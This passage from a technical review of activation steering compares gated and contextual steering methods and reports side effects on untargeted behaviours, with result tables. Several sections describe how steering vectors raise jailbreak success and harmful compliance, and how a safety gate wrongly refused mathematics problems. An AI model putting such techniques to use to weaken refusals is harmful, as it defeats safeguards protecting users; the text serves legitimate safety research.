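| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

DSAS improved both rules on all three models. But adding a gate does not always help. CAST, which uses one, was much worse than plain addition on Gemma, although on the larger Qwen model it beat LinEAS even when LinEAS used DSAS.

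In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Plain steering turned an unrelated story about an old man in a forest into text about programming or ancient China. With DSAS, the story continued normally, even at twice the strength. When the prompt was about a banana-eating monkey, the bananas disappeared, but with additive steering the story turned into nonsense about a text file.

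If the classifier can't separate the two kinds of text, p stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this a safe failure because the method reverts to ordinary steering. Their reasoning doesn't hold for a classifier that is confidently wrong about text unlike its training examples.

### Computing the coefficient from the activation

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the activation set the coefficient directly:

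h′ = h + (q · h + b)v

Training sets the vector q and the constant b at each layer, while v stays fixed. The intervention is an additive shift of b when q = 0 and the hard clamp when q = −v and b = s. Its form matches that of LoReFT, the flexible clamp described earlier, except that LoReFT also learns v. Because the coefficient can be negative, the intervention can push in opposite directions within one response. In one example, a Llama model rewrote the same text positively in one field of a structured document and negatively in another, which no fixed coefficient could do.

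The experiments covered 11 tasks, such as reasoning step by step, translating without being asked to, and avoiding repetition. Each task had 50 to 200 labelled prompts for finding v, 10 example answers for training q and b, and 50 test prompts. The table shows average accuracy with the same steering vectors throughout.

| Model | Fixed coefficient | DSAS | Contextual coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
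| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1 | 67.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 76.6 | 88.0 |

The gains varied widely by task. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 93.8% for avoiding repetition and from 42% to 76% for step-by-step reasoning. It barely changed for positive sentiment or safety refusals, and fell from 81.8% to 77% for pompous vocabulary. A fixed intervention is apparently enough to change style, but not for tasks in which different tokens need different treatment.

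DSAS hardly helped here, although it had helped with toxicity. Hsu and colleagues point out that it uses a single strength for all layers, and that its gate learns when to steer rather than how much. The test may be another reason, because each model was supposed to show the target behaviour on every test prompt, so there were no neutral prompts that a gate could leave unsteered.

The steering direction accounts for only part of the contextual method's success. With a random direction in place of v, the method scored 72.4% on Qwen, more than the fixed coefficient scored with v. On the three Llama models, it scored 5 to 11 points less than the fixed coefficient with v. Training thousands of numbers per layer on example answers is evidently effective even without the right direction, and a fixed coefficient has only one number to adjust.

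The method had some of the smallest side effects of those compared. When the researchers steered towards one task and tested all 11, the method did about as well as a fixed coefficient for two of the three target tasks and about as well as LoRA for the third. It avoided the severe losses that LoRA and another form of fine-tuning sometimes caused. Tuning was also 20 to 49 times faster, because it didn't require generating and grading full answers at every candidate strength.

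### Graded strength and the meaning of "some"

Some behaviours should change by different amounts on different inputs. For example, people usually take "some pets sleep in the sun" to mean that not all do, but rarely take "the soup is warm" to mean that it is not hot. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) used 121 word pairs like some/all and warm/hot to compare a uniform shift with a graded one.

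For each pair of a weak and a strong word, such as "some" and "all", Cho had GPT-4o write sentences with the weak word, the strong word and the negated strong word ("not all"). The steering direction ran from the "all" reading to the "not all" reading. Cho extracted activations from four models, shifted the weak sentences' activations along this direction, and counted how often the result was more similar to the "not all" sentence than to the "all" sentence. The uniform rule used the same coefficient for every pair, while the graded rule used five coefficients, with the largest for pairs like "some" and "all".

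Both rules made the "not all" reading much more common, and the uniform rule had the larger effect. But it also erased the differences between word pairs. The rank correlation between each pair's score before and after steering was −0.02 to 0.05, compared with 0.27 to 0.39 for the graded rule.

This is consistent with addition keeping activations in the same order along v, because the score is the share of sentences that cross a dividing line. Once a strong shift has moved nearly all of them across, that share no longer reflects the original order.

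Cho assigned the five strengths in advance, so the order of the results partly reflects the order of those settings. The study shows that graded strength can preserve differences that a uniform shift removes, but it does not show that a gate could set the right strengths automatically. Cho also measured only the similarity between activations, not the text the models would have generated.

### Editing only some entries

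Once a gate opens, an additive rule changes every entry of the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two tests for each entry i:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α × g(h) × aᵢ × bᵢ(h) × vᵢ

Here g is a gate for the whole token, from CAST or DSAS. The factor aᵢ is 1 if the entry clearly separates wanted from unwanted text in the training examples, and 0 otherwise. The measure of separation is the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value on that entry than a random wanted one. With 700 examples of each kind, aᵢ is 1 if this probability is below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

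The factor bᵢ(h) depends on the current token. The researchers fit one bell curve to the entry's values in wanted text and another to its values in unwanted text. They edit the entry only if its current value is more likely under the curve for unwanted text.

They tested toxicity and the removal of seven concepts, such as babies and balloons, under nearly the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as the DSAS study. The table shows the percentage of toxic completions and how often the unwanted concept appeared relative to the unsteered model.

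| Method | Toxicity, Gemma 3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen3 1.7B | Concepts, Gemma | Concepts, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 65 | 67 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49 | 61 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68 | 66 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53 | 59 |

On Gemma, toxicity fell from 3.52% with DSAS alone to 0.48% with GAPS, but perplexity rose from 15.8 to 16.5. Adding only the second test, bᵢ, to DSAS cut toxicity to 1.26% without raising perplexity, which was 15.3, and left the MMLU score almost unchanged. The second test also did better than the first in seven of the eight combinations of model, gate and task.

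The second test assumes that wanted and unwanted text are equally common, which Fereidouni and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose the four tokens' projections are values of one entry, with class means of −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If the classes are equally common, the boundary is 0. If only 2% of tokens need correction, the evidence for the unwanted class has to be 49 times as strong as the evidence against it. The boundary then moves to −2.6, and B no longer qualifies for correction. But GAPS applies this test only to tokens that pass an earlier gate. If that gate performs like the one in the 1,000-request example, 28% of the tokens that reach the second test need correction. The boundary is then about −0.6, and B qualifies again.

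Editing fewer entries is not necessarily more selective, because leaving out entries also changes the direction of the edit. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and we add only its second entry, (0, 0.8), the projection onto v rises by 0.64 instead of 1, and the activation also moves 0.48 at right angles to v.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, go further and edit at most 100 entries in the whole model. Their method, AUSteer, compares each entry's value on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. If r is the larger of two shares, the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher value and the share in which it has the lower, the rule is

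h′ᵢ = hᵢ × (1 + αr) or h′ᵢ = hᵢ × (1 − αr)

with the plus sign for entries that are usually higher for correct answers. With α = 1 and r = 0.8, an entry at 2 rises to 3.6. But an entry at −2 falls to −3.6, away from the values typical of correct answers. Feng and colleagues regard keeping the sign as an advantage, though it means that the rule can push an entry the wrong way.

In Llama 2 7B, steering one entry of one attention head raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while the better of two methods that steer the whole head reached 73.7%. The entry was the best of about 32 tried, so some of its lead may be due to chance.

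The full method has broader support. On five tests of common sense and arithmetic, its better variant averaged 61.3% on Llama 2 7B, 84.0% on Gemma 2 9B and 83.2% on Qwen3 8B, compared with 59.5%, 82.1% and 80.8% for the best competing method. Choosing the entries at random cut the Gemma score to 79.1%, close to the unsteered 78.2%, so most of the gain depends on the choice of entries. These tests measure only improvement on the target task, so they don't show that editing 100 entries harms unrelated abilities less than editing thousands.

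### Making the correction vanish on harmless inputs

A correction can also be built so that it is close to zero on harmless inputs, with no threshold at all. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one computed from the activation:

h′ = h + λMPh

P is a matrix that removes everything harmless activations normally contain, M turns what is left into a refusal vector, and λ sets the strength. The construction has three steps:

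1. Collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions in which they are almost always close to zero. Together these directions form the null space.
2. Let P keep only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, so that Ph ≈ 0 for harmless prompts.
3. Fit M by regression so that MPh ≈ r for malicious prompts, where r is the refusal vector. A penalty on large values limits overfitting, and a formula gives the solution directly.

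Suppose that activations have two entries and that all the harmless ones in the training set lie along the first axis. The projection P then keeps only the second entry, so a harmless activation at (5, 0) gets no edit. If training maps a malicious activation at (4, 3) to the full refusal vector, a better disguised attack at (4, 1) gets a third of that vector, and a new kind of harmless request at (4, 2) gets two thirds. The guarantee that harmless requests go unedited covers only those that resemble the harmless training prompts. Even for those it is approximate, because real activations are rarely exactly zero in any direction.

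Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions. They measured usefulness by averaging four scores: one for answering safe questions that contain alarming words, one for following instructions, and two from mathematics tests.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Refusal vector everywhere | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attacks refused | 48% | 100% | 81% | 92% |
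| | Usefulness | 67.1 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Attacks refused | 21% | 100% | 67% | 97% |
| | Usefulness | 77.6 | 19.7 | 30.1 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attacks refused | 25% | 99% | 73% | 98% |
| | Usefulness | 63.8 | 2.4 | 25.3 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many attacks as steering everywhere, with almost no loss of usefulness. It did less well in Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' toxicity test, where plain addition beat it on two of three models. They attribute this to the size of AlphaSteer's matrix. For activations of 4,096 entries, the matrix has almost 17 million numbers, compared with 4,097 for a DSAS classifier, so it can easily overfit a few dozen sentences.

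### Finding the least disruptive edit

AlphaSteer protects particular inputs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect other concepts on every input. An edit from h to x changes the projection onto another concept's direction f by f · (x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all other concepts gives what they call collateral damage:

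damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where the matrix Σ records how costly a change in each direction is. Nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts, so the researchers estimate Σ from activations on ordinary text, by averaging the products of every pair of entries. Changes are costly in directions along which ordinary activations are large. Their method, COAST, then looks for the x with the least damage that has the same length as h and a chosen cosine with v.

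If changes in every direction do equal damage, the best edit is the rotation to a fixed angle described earlier. Otherwise, the best edit changes the activation less in the directions where changes do more damage. For example, let h = (0, 0.8, 0.6), v = (1, 0, 0) and the target cosine be 0.6. Rotation gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). If a change in the second entry does ten times as much damage as an equal change in the third, the best edit gives about (0.6, 0.73, 0.32). Excluding the required change along v, this reduces the damage from 0.27 to 0.12. COAST finds such points by taking small steps along the set of allowed activations, which slows text generation by 0.9 to 4%.

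The researchers steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured their accuracy on six short benchmarks. Models steered with COAST were up to 20 points more accurate than models steered by addition at the same rate of compliance. COAST's advantage over plain rotation was small when averaged over all steering strengths.

| Model | Compliance, rotation | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
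|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Most of the gain over addition therefore came from rotating the activation, not from estimating which directions are damaging to change. Nguyen and colleagues also report that damage and accuracy correlated below −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5 14B. But they varied the steering strength, and stronger steering lowers accuracy while increasing almost any measure of edit size. A better test would check whether their damage measure predicts accuracy more closely than the distance between x and h does.

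### What a gate costs

Every gate needs examples of what to correct and what to leave alone, ranging from 64 sentences for a DSAS classifier to more than 8,000 prompts for CAST's harmfulness gate. A fixed additive vector also needs labelled examples, but not a sample of the other requests users might make.

Gates also add settings to tune. *PatchBench* (2026) tuned CAST by trying thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. At that resolution, searching the first 15 layers, as *C-ΔΘ* does, and both directions means comparing about 30,000 gates. Most are nearly identical to their neighbours, so the danger of overfitting is smaller than it would be with 30,000 unrelated gates. *PatchBench* also used separate validation data to choose among them. But validation prompts of the same kind as the training prompts don't test how a gate handles other kinds of prompts.

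Sheng and colleagues found that CAST scored 0% on both mathematics tests with all three models, because its gate classified the problems as malicious and the models refused them. The same gate worked well on safe questions containing alarming words. Llama still answered 90% of these, so a test using only such questions would have missed the failure.

The gate also seems to have missed some attacks. On Qwen, CAST left the refusal rate for one well-known jailbreak at 25%, the same as without steering, while adding AlphaSteer's refusal vector everywhere raised it to 100%.

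The failure on mathematics can be avoided. In Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' toxicity test, CAST left the MMLU accuracy of the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, unchanged at about 74%. They used a different gate and excluded settings that lowered accuracy too much. How well a gate works depends heavily on how carefully researchers fit it, and they have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. AlphaSteer easily beat CAST in its own paper but not in the DSAS paper, and DSAS did little better than a fixed coefficient when Hsu and colleagues tested it.

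## Side effects on behaviours that were not targeted

A gate controls which inputs an edit reaches, but even on intended inputs the edit can change behaviours other than the target. A vector for short answers may also make a model give fewer examples, and one for openness may make the model easier to persuade to give harmful answers. Some of these side effects follow from simple geometry, while others depend on how later layers transform the edit or on the examples that produced the direction.

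### How an edit reaches other behaviours

Suppose that activations have two entries and that two behaviours have the directions

v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.3, 0.954)

The unit vectors v₁ and v₂ have a cosine of 0.3. An activation at (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto v₁ and about 1.55 onto v₂. Adding 10v₁ moves it to (12, 1), where the projections are 12 and about 4.55. The second projection has risen by 3, although only the first was targeted. In general, a shift of α along one direction changes the projection onto another by α times their cosine.

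With only two directions, the overlap is easy to remove. Subtracting 0.3v₂ from v₁ leaves (0.91, −0.286), which is at right angles to v₂. Adding about 11 times this vector raises the first projection by 10 without changing the second, with an edit only 5% longer than before. In a real model, superposition makes it impossible to remove the overlap with every other concept at once.

Later layers can combine orthogonal directions, so an edit along one can still affect other behaviours. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 5), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the activation's projections onto two such directions, and its output promotes a third behaviour. On a token with ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 2, the neuron is off, but raising ρ₁ to 5 gives an output of 2. On a token where ρ₂ is −2, raising ρ₁ to 5 leaves the neuron off, so the side effect depends on the text.

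For a small push along the direction for behaviour i, the effect on behaviour j is roughly

effect ≈ α × (v_i · g_j)

where g_j is the gradient for behaviour j, as in the earlier formula for questions that move the wrong way. A direction that produces a behaviour need not match the gradient to which the behaviour responds. Let g₁ = (1, −0.6) and g₂ = (1, 1) in the example. Each direction then strengthens its own behaviour, and steering along v₁ also strengthens the second behaviour, by 1 per unit. But steering along v₂ weakens the first behaviour, by 0.27 per unit. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0.3 in either order, so it can't predict both effects.

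The examples used to compute a direction are another source of side effects, because a difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups of examples. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. It was almost orthogonal (cosine −0.016) to the direction that changes which answer a model prefers. They conclude that it mostly encoded confidence. Steering with it often made models stop choosing between the answers.

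Better examples may not help if the model has learned two behaviours together. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues trained two models on documents about invented characters, such as one that explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone produced neither behaviour. After further training on the duck style only, the models also began to discourage friendships. Across three such characters, the behaviour left out of the further training appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Activation steering towards one behaviour could also bring out the other, without the further training.

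### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

Ong, Sim and colleagues measured side effects on a much larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026). The 67 behaviours they studied range from using analogies to refusing borderline requests. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They added each vector at five strengths, none of which made the text degenerate, and generated answers to 96 prompts. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured each side effect as the change in a behaviour's score from the weakest to the strongest setting.

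| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects per vector | about 22 | about 32 | about 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs with opposite effects on each other | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variation explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Steering towards one behaviour sometimes had large effects on others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. These effects aren't just the result of disturbing the model, because steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

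One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in side effects in each model. Many vectors make the model either more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and explanation, or terser. Steering towards one of the elaborate behaviours is therefore likely to increase the others. About half of the individual side effects, including many of those on safety behaviours in the Gemma models, mostly reflect something other than this pattern.

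The asymmetry in the two-dimensional example also occurs in practice. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, 18% to 26% do so in opposite directions. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Similarity between steering directions explained little of the variation in side effects. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19%, and the best of several refined measures explained 23%. The best measure differed between models, so a researcher would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

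### Forecasting before steering

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the side effects from unsteered text alone. Their method has three steps:

1. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe, r_j, that predicts the judge's score from activations a few layers above the steering layer.
2. Fit a matrix, W, that predicts the activation at that higher layer from the activation at the steering layer.
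3. Predict the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as (Wv_i) · r_j.

The prediction has the same form as v_i · g_j, with Wᵀr_j as an estimate of the gradient, so the predicted effect of steering i on j can differ from that of steering j on i. Fitting the prediction took 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered texts per model, whereas measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered texts.

The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of a vector whose effects were not used in the fitting. It covers only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

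| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beat the cosine but fell well short of the limit. Most of the shortfall comes from the probes, because giving them the steered model's real activations clearly improved the results only in Gemma 3 12B. With all 67 behaviours included, the correlation in Gemma 3 4B fell to 0.22, below the 0.26 achieved by ignoring the steering vector and predicting each behaviour's average response to the other vectors.

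For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The plain cosine was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top 10%, which was not significantly different from the forecast. Knowing which behaviours generally react to steering was more useful for predicting the size of an effect. The forecast can help developers choose what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

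The measurements also depend on the judge. A second model ranked the answers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings met the preset standard for agreement on only four. The finding that side effects are common doesn't depend on the ratings for any single behaviour, but the result for a particular pair of behaviours may.

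### Predicting the side effects of SAE features

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan asked a similar question about SAE features. Duan took 300 features from each of four models and added each feature's decoder direction, with a coefficient of one, at the last token of many short texts. Two measures describe how cleanly a feature steers:

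- Stability is the average cosine between the change in next-word scores on one text and the average change over all texts, ignoring its sign. A value of 1 means that the feature always pushes the output along the same line.
- Collateral is the number of features in a later SAE that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output.

The predictors were statistics available without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours, how often it activates alongside other features, and how strongly it directly promotes particular words. A regression on these statistics predicted the number of disturbed features with a rank correlation of 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia 70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

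Duan then used such regressions to pick 25 to 32 features per model that were predicted to steer cleanly and an equal number predicted not to, and tested both groups on new texts. Each cell gives the result for the group predicted to steer cleanly, then the result for the other group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Stability (higher is better) | Collateral (lower is better) |
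|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538* | 3.49, 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879, 0.803* | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.433, 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.209, 0.281* |

The screening helped on both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama, the chosen features disturbed about a quarter fewer other features for the same effect on the output, which could justify a test that takes so little compute. But stability was only about 0.2 in both groups, so even a feature that passed the screening changed the output in very different ways from one text to another.

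Overlap between features explains part of this. In GPT-2, the best single predictor of collateral changes was how much neighbouring features crowded the steered feature's direction, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the feature's direct effect on word scores was a better predictor. Duan counted changes inside the network rather than in behaviour, so some of the disturbed features may have no visible effect on the text.

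### Entanglement between safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at behaviours that matter for safety. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and tested them on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects is

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

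over all datasets outside the target area. If two scores out of four change by +10 and −10 points and the others stay the same, the average change is zero but entanglement is about 7. The formula counts improvements as well as damage, so it measures how much else changed and not how much harm steering did.

Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as flattery and prolonging conversations, and for moral and political judgements. In these areas it exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

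The direction of the change was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma 2 2B more left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning. Steering toward compliance with harmful requests made Llama much more biased but had almost no effect on bias in Qwen2.5 7B. In some Qwen settings, reducing one kind of bias increased another, much as amplifying Anthropic's gender-bias feature had raised age bias.

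Results also varied with the steering rule, and no rule was best throughout. Siu and colleagues scored each method by dividing its gain on the target behaviour by its entanglement. For harmful compliance, methods that removed a direction or reset it to a reference value scored 4.5 to 9.4. Three additive methods scored −0.7 to 0.9, so they changed other behaviours more than they improved the target. For bias, one of the additive methods had the highest score in two of the three models. For hallucination, no method scored above 1.7. The methods also differed in the layers and tokens they edited, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the rule.

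By default, the researchers rejected directions that greatly changed the model's output on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. Replacing the check with a CAST gate brought entanglement back down for harmful compliance without weakening the intended effect. The gate worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set its threshold. Even with the gate, steering Llama to stop contradicting the text it was given made it more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

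### Ordinary traits and resistance to attacks

The over-refusal vectors that Goyal and Daumé tested were meant to reduce refusals, so it is not very surprising that they weakened resistance to jailbreaks. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors for traits not obviously connected to refusal can do the same. They built contrastive activation addition vectors for traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded, with and without two simple, published jailbreaks.

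Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually below 15 points. In one exception, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a jailbreak brought it to 80%. Steering towards openness or sycophancy also generally made attacks easier. Surprisingly, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder.

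The researchers trace these effects to overlap with a refusal direction, computed as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Attacks became easier when the steering vector pointed against this direction and harder when it pointed along it. The cosine between the two explained 85% to 91% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. In Qwen2.5 32B, each 0.1 decrease in the cosine was associated with an increase in attack success of about 19 points per unit of steering strength.

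The Qwen models also refused many more harmless requests when the steering vector pointed along the refusal direction, and fewer when it pointed against it. A vector that seems to make a model safer may therefore do so partly by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

To test whether the overlap causes the change, Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted it from each vector, as in the two-dimensional example. This reduced the average effect on attack success by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. If the overlap were the whole cause, the effect should have nearly disappeared. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the part they removed. The cosine is therefore a good indicator of the danger in these experiments, but the overlap it measures explains only a small part of the effect.

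A vector's cosine with the refusal direction may not be a good indicator of its effect on refusal in other settings. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the two in any of their three models. Both studies included Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. Ong and colleagues measured refusal on ordinary and borderline requests, without jailbreaks, and used about 50 vectors per model. The other study's significance tests imply that it used only about nine, and in a sample that small, a few vectors at either extreme can produce a strong correlation. A low cosine with refusal is therefore weak evidence that a vector is safe.

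Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learned which part of the vector to remove instead of relying on a known refusal direction. They trained a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting changes in the vector's intended effect and in refusals of harmless requests. (Their method, CAST, is unrelated to the gate of the same name.) The table shows the average attack success rate for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness vectors.

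| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned correction also worked against types of attack that were not in its training data. The results show that a vector can keep most of its intended effect without making the model less safe, at least for these three behaviours, which the researchers chose because they are easy to steer. On Qwen2.5 7B, the corrected vector made the model harder to attack than it was without steering. The training rewards extra refusals of harmful requests, so the correction may add some resistance as well as remove the vulnerability that steering caused.

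This kind of correction protects only the behaviours someone thought to include. The same is true of *STR* (2026), which trains a replacement for one of the model's MLPs to preserve a specified list of behaviours during steering.

### When the target score hides the failure

A side effect can also be mistaken for success if it improves the score used to measure the target behaviour. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The aggregate scores did not show this difference.

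Suppose, for example, that a model gives a stereotyped answer 50% of the time, a non-stereotyped one 30% and an unrelated one 20%. Steering cuts unrelated answers to 5% and raises non-stereotyped ones to 45%. The share of non-stereotyped answers has risen by half, but the model gives stereotyped answers as often as before. Reporting all three shares would reveal the problem.

Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. This unconfirmed hypothesis matters because most people use fine-tuned models.

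Li, Song and colleagues worked out exactly how a similar failure enters BBQ, a widely used test of bias. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is

score = share of questions answered × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the second share counts only the questions that the model answers with something other than "unknown". A model that answers fewer questions therefore gets a score closer to zero, even if its preference for stereotypes doesn't change.

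On questions about religion, steering Qwen2.5 7B lowered the bias score slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, but it also reduced the share of questions answered from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing the score by that share gives the bias among the questions the model did answer, which rose from 0.089 to 0.148.

Choosing "unknown" is right when the information is missing, so part of the lower answer rate is a real improvement. But the steered model also chose "unknown" when the text contained the answer. In a test of 1,500 such questions, steering changed 20.8% of the responses to an incorrect "unknown".

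The distortion did not appear in every setting. Across 99 settings, the lower answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in 17% of them, and for all of it in 11%. Llama 3.2 3B answered about as many questions as before, and its bias decreased on questions with a known answer. Strong steering may also have contributed. The rule subtracts αρv, so the α = 8 used in the main experiments turns a projection of ρ into −7ρ, whereas α = 1 would remove it.

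The researchers then built a direction from gradients, choosing the one that most changes the model's preference between the two answers without directly promoting "unknown". On Qwen2.5 7B, this direction distorted the answer rate one-fourteenth as much as the original direction and changed the preference four times as much. A direction built without the condition about "unknown" worked about equally well. The gain therefore came from choosing a direction by how it affects the model's answers rather than by how the activations for two sets of examples differ.

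## Effects that build up, fade or are resisted over a long output

Most tests of side effects score a finished answer as a whole, so they don't show whether the effect of steering grew, faded or reversed as the model wrote. An edit made early in an answer can still affect the text hundreds of tokens later, even if steering has stopped.

### Persistence through text and cache

An edit can persist through the words it changes, since an answer that opens with "Sorry" will probably go on to refuse.

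An edit can also persist through the attention cache. The software stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The key determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information that gets weighted. Both are computed from the activation, so an edit at one layer alters the keys and values in the layers above. If steering is turned off partway through a conversation, the model keeps using the altered cache unless the software recomputes it. Even then, the text generated under steering remains in the context.

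The cache can't build up an effect without limit, because attention takes a weighted average of values. Suppose that steered tokens receive a share w of a later token's attention. Ignoring layer normalisation and changes in the attention weights, the later token receives an extra

w × α × W_V v

where W_V is the matrix that turns activations into values. If all tokens are steered, w is 1 however long the text gets. If someone steers only a 20-token prompt and attention is spread evenly, w falls to 0.1 after 180 tokens of answer. If they steer only the answer, w rises to 0.9 over the same stretch.

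Each time attention carries the effect of steering to a later token, the effect moves up at least one layer, so its spread through the cache ends at the top of the network. Only a newly generated token can bring the effect back to the bottom. If steering is applied at a single layer, the activations entering that layer on later tokens therefore change only if the text has changed.

### A constant push with carry-over

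A short recurrence shows when a repeated push builds up. Let d be the distance between the steered text and what the model would have written without steering, measured along the target behaviour. Each token keeps a fraction r of the previous distance and adds a constant push b:

d(next) = r × d + b

If r is below 1, d settles at b/(1 − r). Otherwise it grows without limit. In the table, d starts at zero and b = 1.

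| Carry-over r | After 10 tokens | After 50 tokens | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

The same number, r, also determines how the distance changes after steering stops. With r = 0.8, a distance of 4.5 shrinks to about 0.5 over the next ten tokens, while with r = 1 it does not shrink.

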